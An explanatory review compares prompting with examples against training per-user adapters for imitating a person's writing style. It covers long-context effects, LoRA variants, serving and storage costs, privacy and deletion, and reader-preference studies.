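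Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise with newer models in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026). They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. A generated review passed if its LUAR embedding was as close to the person's reviews as texts by the same author usually are to each other. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never.

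Gemini led, but it copied heavily from the samples. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples, while comparing the reviewers' own texts with each other found 58 exact matches. A more detailed prompt, which described style features and strongly forbade copying, still produced 690 matches. This prompt changed the other models' pass rates by at most three percentage points. The near-zero rates probably exaggerate the failure, because LUAR also picks up traits common to machine-written prose, but they provide no evidence that newer models have solved the problem.

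When the samples are the user's own emails, the model should copy a standard sign-off exactly but should not repeat a sentence about last month's invoice. Patel and colleagues warn that generated texts can both repeat old sentences and invent figures.

### How many examples

When context windows grew, researchers began to test many-shot learning, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on classification tasks with many labels kept rising with thousands of examples. Retrieving the best examples helped less as the number in the prompt grew. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven open models with prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily, gains on summarisation slowed, and reasoning tasks followed no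 clear pattern.

Style imitation seems to level off with far fewer examples. Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten and found very little change on any of their four measures. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts per author and found that five worked best. This is probably because a task with a hundred labels needs at least one example of each, whereas every email shows the same person's greeting, sentence length and sign-off, so a sixth email mostly repeats the first five.

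Some results favour using more examples. Yazan and colleagues retrieved 50 items for headlines and tweets because they found that more items could raise the score, and Yoon and colleagues got their best results with 20. These experiments measured word overlap or correct labels, and extra relevant items can raise those scores without improving the style. A few examples may also not be enough for rare situations. Perhaps only two or three of the 200 emails turn down a friend or offer condolences, and five chosen at random would probably include none of them.

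On this evidence, about five emails give most of the stylistic benefit that prompting can offer, and the other 195 are useful mainly as a pool to choose from. Neither of the two experiments on the number of style samples used more than 20, so the effect of putting all 200 emails in the prompt is largely unknown.

### Position and length

Putting in all 200 emails would make a prompt of 60,000 tokens, and models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input. Researchers have known this since 2023, and it is still true of newer models. In *General Decision Models* (2026), accuracy fell for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 as the input grew. Both were least accurate when the sentence containing the answer was near the middle, in inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

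The position of the request matters too. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of a long prompt filled with other material. The accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle when the other material was solved problems and the prompt was 64,000 tokens long. Under the same conditions, its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 lost at most 4 percentage points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the prompt length. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, but drops of that size are unlikely to be chance.

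Unsolved problems may do more damage because it is hard for the model to identify which one to answer. Old messages in an email history create the same ambiguity, since each once needed a reply. This is another reason to include only what the user wrote. It's also safer to put the new message and the instruction after the old emails. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models in the test back to within 4 points of normal accuracy.

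Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separates the effect of length from that of content. Attention gives the relevant passage a share of the total weight equal to

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the passage's attention score and each s_j is the score of another token. Thousands of irrelevant tokens with low scores add little to the sum, while a few close rivals can take much of the weight. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time. When similar statements about codes filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code.

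Liu's models were very small, but the distinction is useful for the emails. Thirty old emails about Thursday meetings can all help the model choose a greeting if they begin with "Hi", but their different times and places can interfere with each other when it needs a fact about one meeting. Tests in which a model has to find one fact therefore show that a long prompt puts the content of the reply at risk, not that it makes the imitation of style worse. If a person uses several styles, though, the model might blend them.

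Some large models now handle long prompts well. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), padding a set of abstract puzzles from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant. However, the comparison starts at about 99,000 tokens, so it doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy between a short prompt and one of that length.

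A longer prompt can also change how a model works on a problem. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred irrelevant tokens made the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B 18% shorter on average, and longer additions cut it by half. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. A simple reply would probably not suffer, but one that has to reconcile three calendars might.

### When personal context makes answers worse

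Personal information can make a model less accurate even in a short prompt. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* compares the answers of 13 models with and without a user profile and retrieved past conversations. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and preferences. Adding it lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on general knowledge and maths questions, whose answers did not depend on the user.

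Models also mentioned personal details where they were irrelevant. On a scale where 100 means no such mentions, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100 to 12 when given the profile, while GPT-5.4-mini fell only to 97. Retrieved conversations alone lowered scores much less, with no model scoring below 84.

Two other effects are harder to see in a single answer. When users asked for advice, the models left out many options that would have suited them. GPT-5.4 included 87% of the useful options when it had no personal information and 34% when it had the profile. The models also agreed with users more. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side.

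These profiles described who the users were, not how they wrote, so a profile limited to style should carry less risk. But real emails contain facts as well as style. A reply declining a client's meeting could mention a medical appointment from an old email to a friend. Another reply could accept a meeting too readily because the person usually accepts them.

Asking the model to first decide whether the personal information was necessary prevented many of the irrelevant mentions. With both a profile and past conversations in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 16 to 91. The share of useful options in its advice rose only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when it had no personal information.

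## How are separate parameters trained and stored for each user?

Fine-tuning avoids sending the old emails with every request, but a complete copy of the model for each user takes a lot of storage. One copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, takes about 15 GB at two bytes per parameter, so copies for a million users would take 15,000 TB. LoRA can reduce this to as little as 5 TB.

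### How LoRA works

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. LoRA, which dates from 2021, keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is called the rank. BA has the same shape as W, but storing B and A takes only r(d + k) numbers instead of dk.

With r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 0, 1) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2), which are multiples of each other. With r = 8, BA can be the sum of eight such matrices. Ax is then eight numbers, each measuring how far the input x points in one direction, and B turns them into a correction to the output. The adapter can therefore respond to only eight features of the input at each matrix. LoRA relies on the assumption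 that adapting a trained model to a narrow purpose takes only a few corrections of this kind.

Many adapters modify only the query and value matrices, which produce the query and value vectors used in attention. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. Its value matrices produce only 512 numbers, because several attention heads share the same values. At rank 8, one user's adapter contains

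- 8 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 57,344 numbers for each query matrix
- 8 × (3,584 + 512) = 32,768 numbers for each value matrix
- 28 × (57,344 + 32,768) = 2,523,136 numbers in all.

That is 5 MB at two bytes each, about the size of a photograph.

### Training one adapter per user

Tan and colleagues call their method One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the general name for methods such as LoRA. The first of OPPU's two stages trains a LoRA adapter on data from users other than the target user, so that the model learns the task, such as writing a headline for an article, and then merges this adapter into the base model.

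The second stage gives each target user a new adapter. B usually starts at zero, so that BA is zero and the model initially behaves as before. For the person with 200 emails, training would then go as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of, say, eight incoming messages with the replies the person really wrote.
2. The model reads each message and its reply. At every position in the reply, the program records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
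3. The program averages −ln p over these tokens. This is the loss. If the model gave "Hi" a probability of 0.24, that token contributes 1.43, and if it gave 0.71, the token contributes 0.34.
4. The program calculates how the loss would change with each number in A and B, and moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers it. W doesn't change.
5. The program repeats this with the next batch until it has gone through all the emails two or three times.

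Two passes through 200 emails take only 50 updates with batches of eight. Tan and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B, using two or three passes and batches of 3 to 16 items. Training adapters for 100 users one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on a server with three graphics cards, or roughly 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user. The time grew about linearly with the number of items.

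When a history contains only the user's texts, without the inputs that prompted them, OPPU trains the model to predict each token of the text from the ones before it. This works less well than training on pairs of inputs and texts. On paper titles, training on pairs of abstracts and titles gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.519, compared with 0.489 for titles alone and 0.476 with no personal adapter. The messages that the old emails answered seem unnecessary in a prompt, but it's probably better to keep them in training data.

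These are some of the results without any retrieved texts in the prompt:

| Task | No personal adapter | Personal adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.600 |
| Star ratings (mean error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.519 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.539 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.191 |

The adapters helped most when the task was to predict a user's judgement. They helped less with writing tasks, and very little with tweets and headlines.

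Tan and colleagues also compared different users' adapters and found cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.7. If all the adapters started from the same random A, that alone would make them similar. The similarity may also mean that training relearned some of the same things for each user, in which case it would make sense to learn them once and share them.

### Running many adapters on one server

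A server can add BA to W before it starts. This makes the adapter free to use, but the model then serves only one person. To serve many people, the server leaves W alone and computes

output = Wx + B(Ax)

The first term uses the same matrix for every user, so the server can combine requests from 50 users into one large multiplication and then add each user's own B(Ax). This saves time because the processor has to read all 15 GB of the base model from memory at each decoding step, and one reading can serve all 50 users. Each adapter adds only 0.03% to the number of parameters a request uses, but the slowdown is larger than 0.03% because graphics processors handle many small multiplications less efficiently than one large one.

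Adapters can stay on disk or in ordinary memory until their users send a request. At 25 GB per second, copying a 5 MB adapter to the graphics processor takes 0.2 milliseconds. Keeping 1,000 recently used adapters in the processor's memory takes 5 GB.

One disadvantage of personal adapters is that users can no longer share a KV cache. Suppose a company puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions in front of every request. An unmodified model can process them once and reuse the stored keys and values for all users. With personal adapters, these keys and values differ between users, so the server has to process and store the instructions separately for each one.

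### Sharing most of the parameters

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, train one LoRA adapter on the data of all users and let each user adjust it. For user u, a weight matrix becomes

W + B c_u A + b_u a_u

B and A are the shared matrices, with a rank of 64. The personal matrix c_u has only 64 × 64 entries and controls how the user combines the 64 shared directions. The last term is an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 4, which can add directions that the shared one lacks. (Li and colleagues also scale the terms by constants.)

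They then looked at adapters trained with OPPU and found that a user's adapters in different layers did very similar things, with similarity scores often above 0.9 out of 1. Their smaller version, PLUME-s, therefore uses one personal adapter for all layers and a rank-1 correction for each. These are the ROUGE-1 scores with Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral:

| Method | Personal parameters | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
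|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all users | none | 0.349 | 0.388 | 0.266 | 0.219 | 0.465 |
| OPPU | 168 million | 0.415 | 0.442 | 0.319 | 0.238 | 0.515 |
| PLUME | 11.4 million | 0.417 | 0.442 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 0.508 |
| PLUME-s | 3.7 million | 0.412 | 0.437 | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.518 |

Personal parameters clearly raised word overlap on most tasks, and PLUME-s did about as well as OPPU with a small fraction of the parameters. But the claimed reduction of over 95% in parameters depends on the size of the OPPU adapter, which has 168 million because it uses rank 64 on all seven weight matrices in each layer. OPPU's original settings, rank 8 on two matrices, would give 3.4 million for this model, slightly fewer than PLUME-s. Li and colleagues justify the larger adapter by reporting that OPPU did much worse at lower ranks in their tests. Training time hardly changed, falling from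 4 hours 53 minutes with OPPU to 4 hours 42 minutes with PLUME-s.

The shared directions may also matter less than one would expect from the design. The c_u matrices make up only 0.9 million of PLUME's 11.4 million personal parameters, and the rest belong to the ordinary rank-4 adapter. When Li and colleagues removed one component of PLUME-s at a time, removing c_u reduced performance the least and removing the rank-1 corrections reduced it the most. For abstracts, performance peaked when these corrections had a rank of about 4, then declined at higher ranks. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the adapter learns accidental details of the training texts. For titles, rank 1 was enough. A small adapter is therefore a reasonable starting point for 200 emails.

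Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, store even less. Their method, TAP-PER, trains eight soft tokens for each user. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, that makes 32,768 numbers per person. A shared network then computes eight more vectors for each request. It gives every item j in the user's history a relevance score s_j and lowers the score of older items:

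s_j − λ_t ln(1 + Δt_j) − λ_o ln(1 + Δπ_j)

Here Δt_j is the time since the item, Δπ_j is the number of places between the item and the request in the history, and the network learns the two λ values. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network transforms the weighted average of the items into eight vectors. The program adds these to the user's own eight vectors and puts the sums in front of the request. A LoRA adapter shared by all users helps the model use them.

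Cao and colleagues count 130 times fewer personal parameters than OPPU's 4.2 million, but this leaves out the user's history. To compute the weights, the system keeps one vector for each old item. For a user with 200 emails, the vectors take 1.6 MB and the soft tokens 0.07 MB, compared with 8.4 MB for an OPPU adapter, so the storage saving would be about fivefold. The system also has about 205 million shared parameters, though their number doesn't grow with the number of users.

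TAP-PER scored highest on all six LaMP tasks in the test. On movie tags its accuracy was 0.751, compared with 0.679 for the best version of OPPU and 0.595 for the model without personalisation. On the two writing tasks the differences were smaller:

| Method | Headlines (ROUGE-1) | Paper titles (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.202 | 0.512 |
| OPPU, adapter only | 0.202 | 0.502 |
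| TAP-PER | 0.219 | 0.538 |

OPPU's adapters gave no improvement here, although they had improved titles in the experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. The base models and settings differed, so a personal adapter evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement. Tests on titles and headlines also don't show whether TAP-PER can imitate a person's style in longer texts. TAP-PER represents each old text by the average of its token vectors, which preserves some information about the words and punctuation but none about their order. The user's own eight soft tokens would have to capture habits such as how sentences begin.

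With these designs, training has to estimate fewer parameters for each user, which helps when a user has little data. That is a better reason to choose them than saving storage, since a few disks can hold 5 TB.

### What does an adapter learn about a person?

In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) used the exported Google search histories of 150 people to collect the web pages they had visited. For each person, they trained a DoRA adapter for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on some of the pages and held out the rest. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They also tested each person's adapter on other people's texts, to separate what is specific to that person from what would help with anybody's texts.

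On held-out pages from the same person's history, the adapter reduced the loss by 0.380 nats per token (a nat is the unit of −ln p), which made the average token about 46% more probable. On pages from other people's histories, it reduced the loss by 0.273 nats. The difference of 0.107 nats is specific to the person and makes the average token about 11% more probable. So more than 70% of the improvement was general, perhaps because the adapter made a small model better at German web pages of any kind.

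OPPU and PLUME do not test how well a stranger's adapter would work. Their first stage trains on other users' data for the same task, so much of the general improvement should come before per-user training begins, but some of the later gains in ROUGE may still be unrelated to the individual user.

Wigbels and colleagues then tested whether each adapter made the model answer questions as its owner did, using 36 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and the answers of 138 participants. Agreement between model and person rose from 27.1% without the adapter to 32.1% with it, before correcting for models' tendency to assign higher probability to answers with common wording. After the researchers subtracted this effect, agreement was 33.7% without the adapter and 32.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

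On questions that a person had answered correctly, the adapters shifted probability towards the correct option. On questions that the person had got wrong, they lowered the probability of the person's chosen answer by 4.3 percentage points. The model had learned facts from the pages and become less likely to repeat the person's mistakes. Wigbels and colleagues suggest that this happened because people look at many pages without remembering their contents. The model's size is another possible reason, since without an adapter it answered only about a third of the questions correctly, compared with about two thirds for the participants.

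This experiment provides little evidence about writing style, because other people wrote most of the pages. It does show that an adapter can store what distinguishes one person's collection of texts from another's, but that storing the texts isn't enough to reproduce what the person knows or how they would answer. An adapter trained on the 200 emails could learn to open with "Hi" and write three short sentences, and still accept a meeting that the person would have declined, because the emails record the decisions but often not the reasons for them.

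### Little data and lost skills

Two hundred emails are few compared with the millions of numbers in an adapter. In an early case study with little data, fine-tuning the whole model helped less than training ten soft tokens. *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry* (Tomanek, Cai and Venugopalan, 2023) reports on a person who types by eye movement because of ALS, a disease that causes paralysis. The person enters the first letter of each word, and a model with 8 billion parameters suggests the full sentence. Without personalisation, the correct sentence was among the model's top five suggestions 22.5% of the time. With 630 training examples, this rose to 26.5% after full fine-tuning and 38.8% with ten trained soft tokens.

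The fully fine-tuned model tended to insert names from the training data where they didn't belong, which in an email could mean greeting the wrong person. When Tomanek and colleagues repeated the experiment with the lines of ten film characters, the soft tokens helped for only four of them.

Fewer parameters aren't always better, though. *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024) compared several small methods on tasks such as predicting whether a particular person would find a text hateful or funny. LoRA averaged 59.5% accuracy, while trained soft tokens averaged 47.6%. Tan and colleagues also got better results from LoRA than from soft tokens. The best choice seems to depend on the task and the amount of data. A sensible precaution is to keep some emails out of training and stop when the loss on them no longer falls, as Wigbels and colleagues did with the web pages.

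Training can also damage skills the model already had, which is known as forgetting. This happened with the adapters trained on web pages. Wigbels and colleagues tested the adapted models on multiple-choice questions from a small control set. Judged by which answer letter they ranked highest, the models did no better than chance. Judged by the probabilities of the answers themselves, they were right 70% to 72% of the time. The models had the knowledge but had lost the ability to respond in the requested form, because they had been trained only to continue web pages.

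According to earlier research that Wigbels and colleagues cite, LoRA learns less new material than full fine-tuning but also disturbs existing abilities less. According to the same research, narrow training without any general data is a common cause of forgetting, so adding some general examples to the training data is one remedy. For the email writer, training on messages paired with replies should also be safer than training on the text of old emails alone, because it preserves the model's ability to respond to requests. Since the adapter is separate from the base model, the program can switch it off for everything except email.

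### Updating, deletion and privacy

As a person's style changes and new emails arrive, their adapter can be updated by training it on the new emails alone. This is quick but may weaken what it learned from the old ones. Retraining on all the emails avoids this and takes minutes at most for a history of this size. Cao and colleagues simulated gradual updates by training on the first half of each user's history and then adding the rest in five portions. Updating only the user's soft tokens steadily improved results on paper titles but helped less with movie tags, where each portion contained only a few items. When they also updated the shared parameters, the final results came within about one point of training from scratch.

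Suppose a user wants the system to stop using one of their 200 emails, perhaps because it contains a client's medical details. If the system puts emails in the prompt, the user can delete that email and it won't appear in later prompts. Deleting it doesn't remove its influence from an adapter that has already been trained, because all 200 emails affected the same parameters. The straightforward solution is to train a new adapter without it.

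Deleting everything about a user is easier if it is all in one file. Designs with shared parameters make this harder, because deleting a user's personal parameters leaves whatever the shared ones learned from that user. PLUME trains its shared matrices on the data of all users, and TAP-PER does the same with its shared network.

Tan and colleagues present privacy as an advantage of adapters, since the user can own the adapter and no old emails need to appear in the prompt. The privacy benefit is greatest if the user trains and runs the model on their own computer. If a company does the training, it has to read the emails, and if it also runs the model, it sees every new message. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may also reveal private information through the text it helps to generate. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about their soft tokens and stored history vectors,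 and recommend encrypting them, restricting access, limiting how long companies keep them, and letting users inspect or delete them.

An adapter also depends on one base model. BA is a correction to a specific W, so it usually doesn't fit a new model's matrices, and even where the dimensions match, the same correction would have a different effect. When the provider replaces the base model, it has to retrain every user's adapter, whereas examples in a prompt work with the new model immediately. Retraining requires that somebody has kept the 200 emails, which weakens the argument that an adapter makes storing them unnecessary.

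### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI's customers now face this problem. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. Organisations that had never used the service lost access to training immediately, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

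Existing fine-tuned models will work only as long as their base models do. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027, along with all their fine-tuned versions. Anyone who fine-tunes one of them on the last possible day will have about a week to use it, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already listed the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on October 23, 2026.

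*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in an email to developers. OpenAI said that fewer uses require fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This is plausible for a business that wants its invoices in a fixed format, but less convincing for personal style, which people often can't put into instructions and which current models pick up only partly from examples. OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning listed "the right tone and style" among the uses of one of its training methods.

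Other companies still offered training in May 2026. Sawers names Google, for Gemini models on Vertex AI, and Amazon, for Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. Microsoft listed four open-weight models on its Foundry platform, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. It also let selected customers train GPT-5, but only with reinforcement fine-tuning. This method rewards answers that a grader scores highly, so it isn't designed for copying 200 emails.

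Microsoft is also keeping some older OpenAI models available for longer. Customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 on Foundry until Microsoft retires the base model, and they can use the fine-tuned versions for another year. For GPT-4o, Microsoft promised existing customers that they can fine-tune the model until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting versions until March 31, 2027.

Anyone with suitable hardware can still train a LoRA adapter for an open-weight model. This is the safer choice for a personal adapter meant to last for years, because no company can switch off a base model that the user has already downloaded.

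## Which imitates a person better, prompt examples or trained parameters?

Two large experiments had opposite results. On the LaMP benchmark, putting a user's old texts in the prompt improved results about fourteen times as much as training an adapter for that user. In the other experiment, experienced writers judged imitations of famous authors, and they mostly rejected those made by prompting and preferred those made by fine-tuning. The experiments used different models, kinds and amounts of text, and measures of success, any of which might help explain the disagreement.

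### Retrieval wins on LaMP

Salemi and Zamani tested both approaches on all seven LaMP tasks with the 11-billion-parameter model FlanT5-XXL. For each prompt, a retrieval program picked four items from the user's history. They trained each LoRA adapter for 50 passes over one user's history and, unlike OPPU, used no other users' data, because they wanted to keep each person's data separate. The experiments produced 37,560 adapters and took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

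Compared with the same model without personalisation, retrieval improved results by 14.92% on average, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on the four writing tasks, using the best setting for each method:

| Task | No personalisation | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| News headlines | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
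| Paper titles | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Tweets | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

Much of the average gain from retrieval came from tasks in which the content of old items helps. The largest gain was in guessing which of two papers a researcher will cite, where accuracy rose from 0.502 to 0.672. The next largest was in email subject lines, which the model can copy from old emails in the same thread. On tweets, where style matters more, BM25 and the two other ordinary search methods lowered the score slightly. Retrieval helped there only when an additional program chose the most suitable search method for each request.

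The adapters also had a disadvantage on two tasks because their training differed from the test. LaMP's tweet histories contain only finished tweets, so Salemi and Zamani trained the adapters to complete a tweet from its opening, then tested them on paraphrasing. For the citation task, they trained the adapters to write an abstract from a title, then tested them on choosing between two papers.

Salemi and Zamani think the main problem was too little data per user. In five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users with longer histories, while across all tasks retrieval became less likely to help as histories grew. This analysis counted only whether a user's result improved or worsened, not by how much. It also compared different users, who may differ in more than history length.

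Paper titles were an exception. In 17 of the 18 cases where an adapter lowered the score, the user wasn't the main author of most of the papers in their history. Senior researchers have long lists of publications that other people largely wrote. The same could happen with sent emails if an assistant or an AI model drafted some of them, so those emails are worth removing before training.

### Readers prefer the fine-tuned imitations

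*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the opposite result. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, and recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each author, three writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. All six received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should say.

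The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained the copies to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. The same procedure would work for sent emails whose incoming messages are missing.

Judges saw a genuine passage by the author next to two imitations, one by a human writer and one by a model. They chose the imitation closer in style to the genuine passage, without knowing which was the model's. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

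| Readers | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of choices | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the differences look larger than they are. If experts choose the AI text 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human text are 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35. The odds ratio divides the first by the second, which gives about 8. Experts therefore chose the fine-tuned model's text nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times. (The shares for prompted AI in the table are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.)

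For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned text more often than the human one. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised the share of readers who chose the AI text by a median of 34 percentage points, with changes ranging from a 12-point fall to a 67-point rise. The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 for generating 100,000 words. At the same price of $25 per million tokens, three passes through the 200 emails would cost $4.50.

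The study compared prompted and fine-tuned texts with human imitations, not with each other. The prompted texts came from three models, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o. The researchers also took extra steps with the fine-tuned texts, regenerating any that left out required content and having GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing. These differences could explain some of the rise from 29% to 74%, but probably not all of it.

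*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results with 131 general readers and majority votes. Experts preferred the human imitation to the prompted one in 72.0% of pairs, and the fine-tuned imitation to the human one in 81.1%. The study used the same expert writers, authors and models as the earlier study, so it isn't an independent replication.

The second paper is more useful for the judges' explanations. Experts discussed narrative voice, syntax and imagery, while general readers mostly rewarded clear, easy-to-follow text. One general reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. General readers also agreed with each other much less than experts did. The experts' choices are therefore better evidence of stylistic likeness.

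### Fine-tuning on a handful of texts

If adapters did badly on LaMP simply because users had too few texts, fine-tuning on seven texts should hardly work at all. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tried this with a method called DITTO, which gets more out of a few texts by comparing them with the model's own drafts. For the email writer, it would work as follows:

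1. The program briefly fine-tunes an adapter on a few of the person's real replies.
2. The model writes several drafts in response to the same incoming messages.
3. The program pairs texts and labels one of each pair as better. A real reply always beats a draft, and a draft from a later round beats one from an earlier round.
4. The program trains the adapter on these pairs, then returns to step 2.

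The training in step 4 uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a preferred text y_w and a rejected text y_l, the loss is

−ln σ( α ln [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − α ln [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to a text, π_ref is the probability that the model gave it at the end of step 1, α is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the real reply and halves that of the draft, the loss falls to 0.22 with α = 1.

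Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the real replies more probable. DITTO also makes the model's own habits less probable, such as opening with "hope this message finds you well", a phrase typical of GPT-4's emails in the study. It can produce new comparisons in every round without more texts from the person. In one test, DITTO's win rate was 70.1% when the model wrote new drafts in each round, and 57.3% when it wrote them all at the start.

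Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors with seven training texts each, using Mistral 7B. GPT-4 saw a real text by the author and chose which of two generated texts was more like it. These are each method's average win rates against the others:

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, seven examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
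| GPT-4, seven examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

With the same model and the same seven texts, even ordinary fine-tuning did better than prompting, so a lack of data alone does not explain why the LaMP adapters were so weak. The choice of model also mattered. On emails and blog posts, prompting GPT-4 worked better than ordinary fine-tuning of the much weaker Mistral, and DITTO's lead over GPT-4 was not statistically significant. Anyone who can train a smaller model but can only prompt the best one faces the same choice between fine-tuning a weaker model and prompting a stronger one.

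Shaikh and colleagues also asked 16 people to judge emails written for them. Each person supplied four sample emails, either written from scratch or edited from a GPT-4 draft. In blind comparisons of new emails, DITTO won 68.8% of the time, ordinary fine-tuning 55.5%, GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt 51.6%, and GPT-4 with instructions that the participants wrote themselves 46.9%. DITTO's lead was statistically significant. The four-point gap between ordinary fine-tuning and prompting with samples could easily be chance, since each method was in only 128 comparisons. The participants chose the emails they preferred, which may not always have been the ones most like their own.

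### A theory of when each method should win

*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Bergemann, 2026) analyses the choice with a simplified mathematical model. Applied to writing style, it treats a person's habits as a list of numbers, called directions. One direction might be sentence length and another the use of an unusual sign-off. Each example provides a noisy measurement of these numbers. Pretraining, the general training that produced the base model, covers some directions but not others.

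The theory treats prompting as a Bayesian update. In a covered direction, the model starts with an expectation from pretraining and combines it with the examples:

estimate = w × (average of the examples) + (1 − w) × (prior expectation)

w = v / (v + σ²/n)

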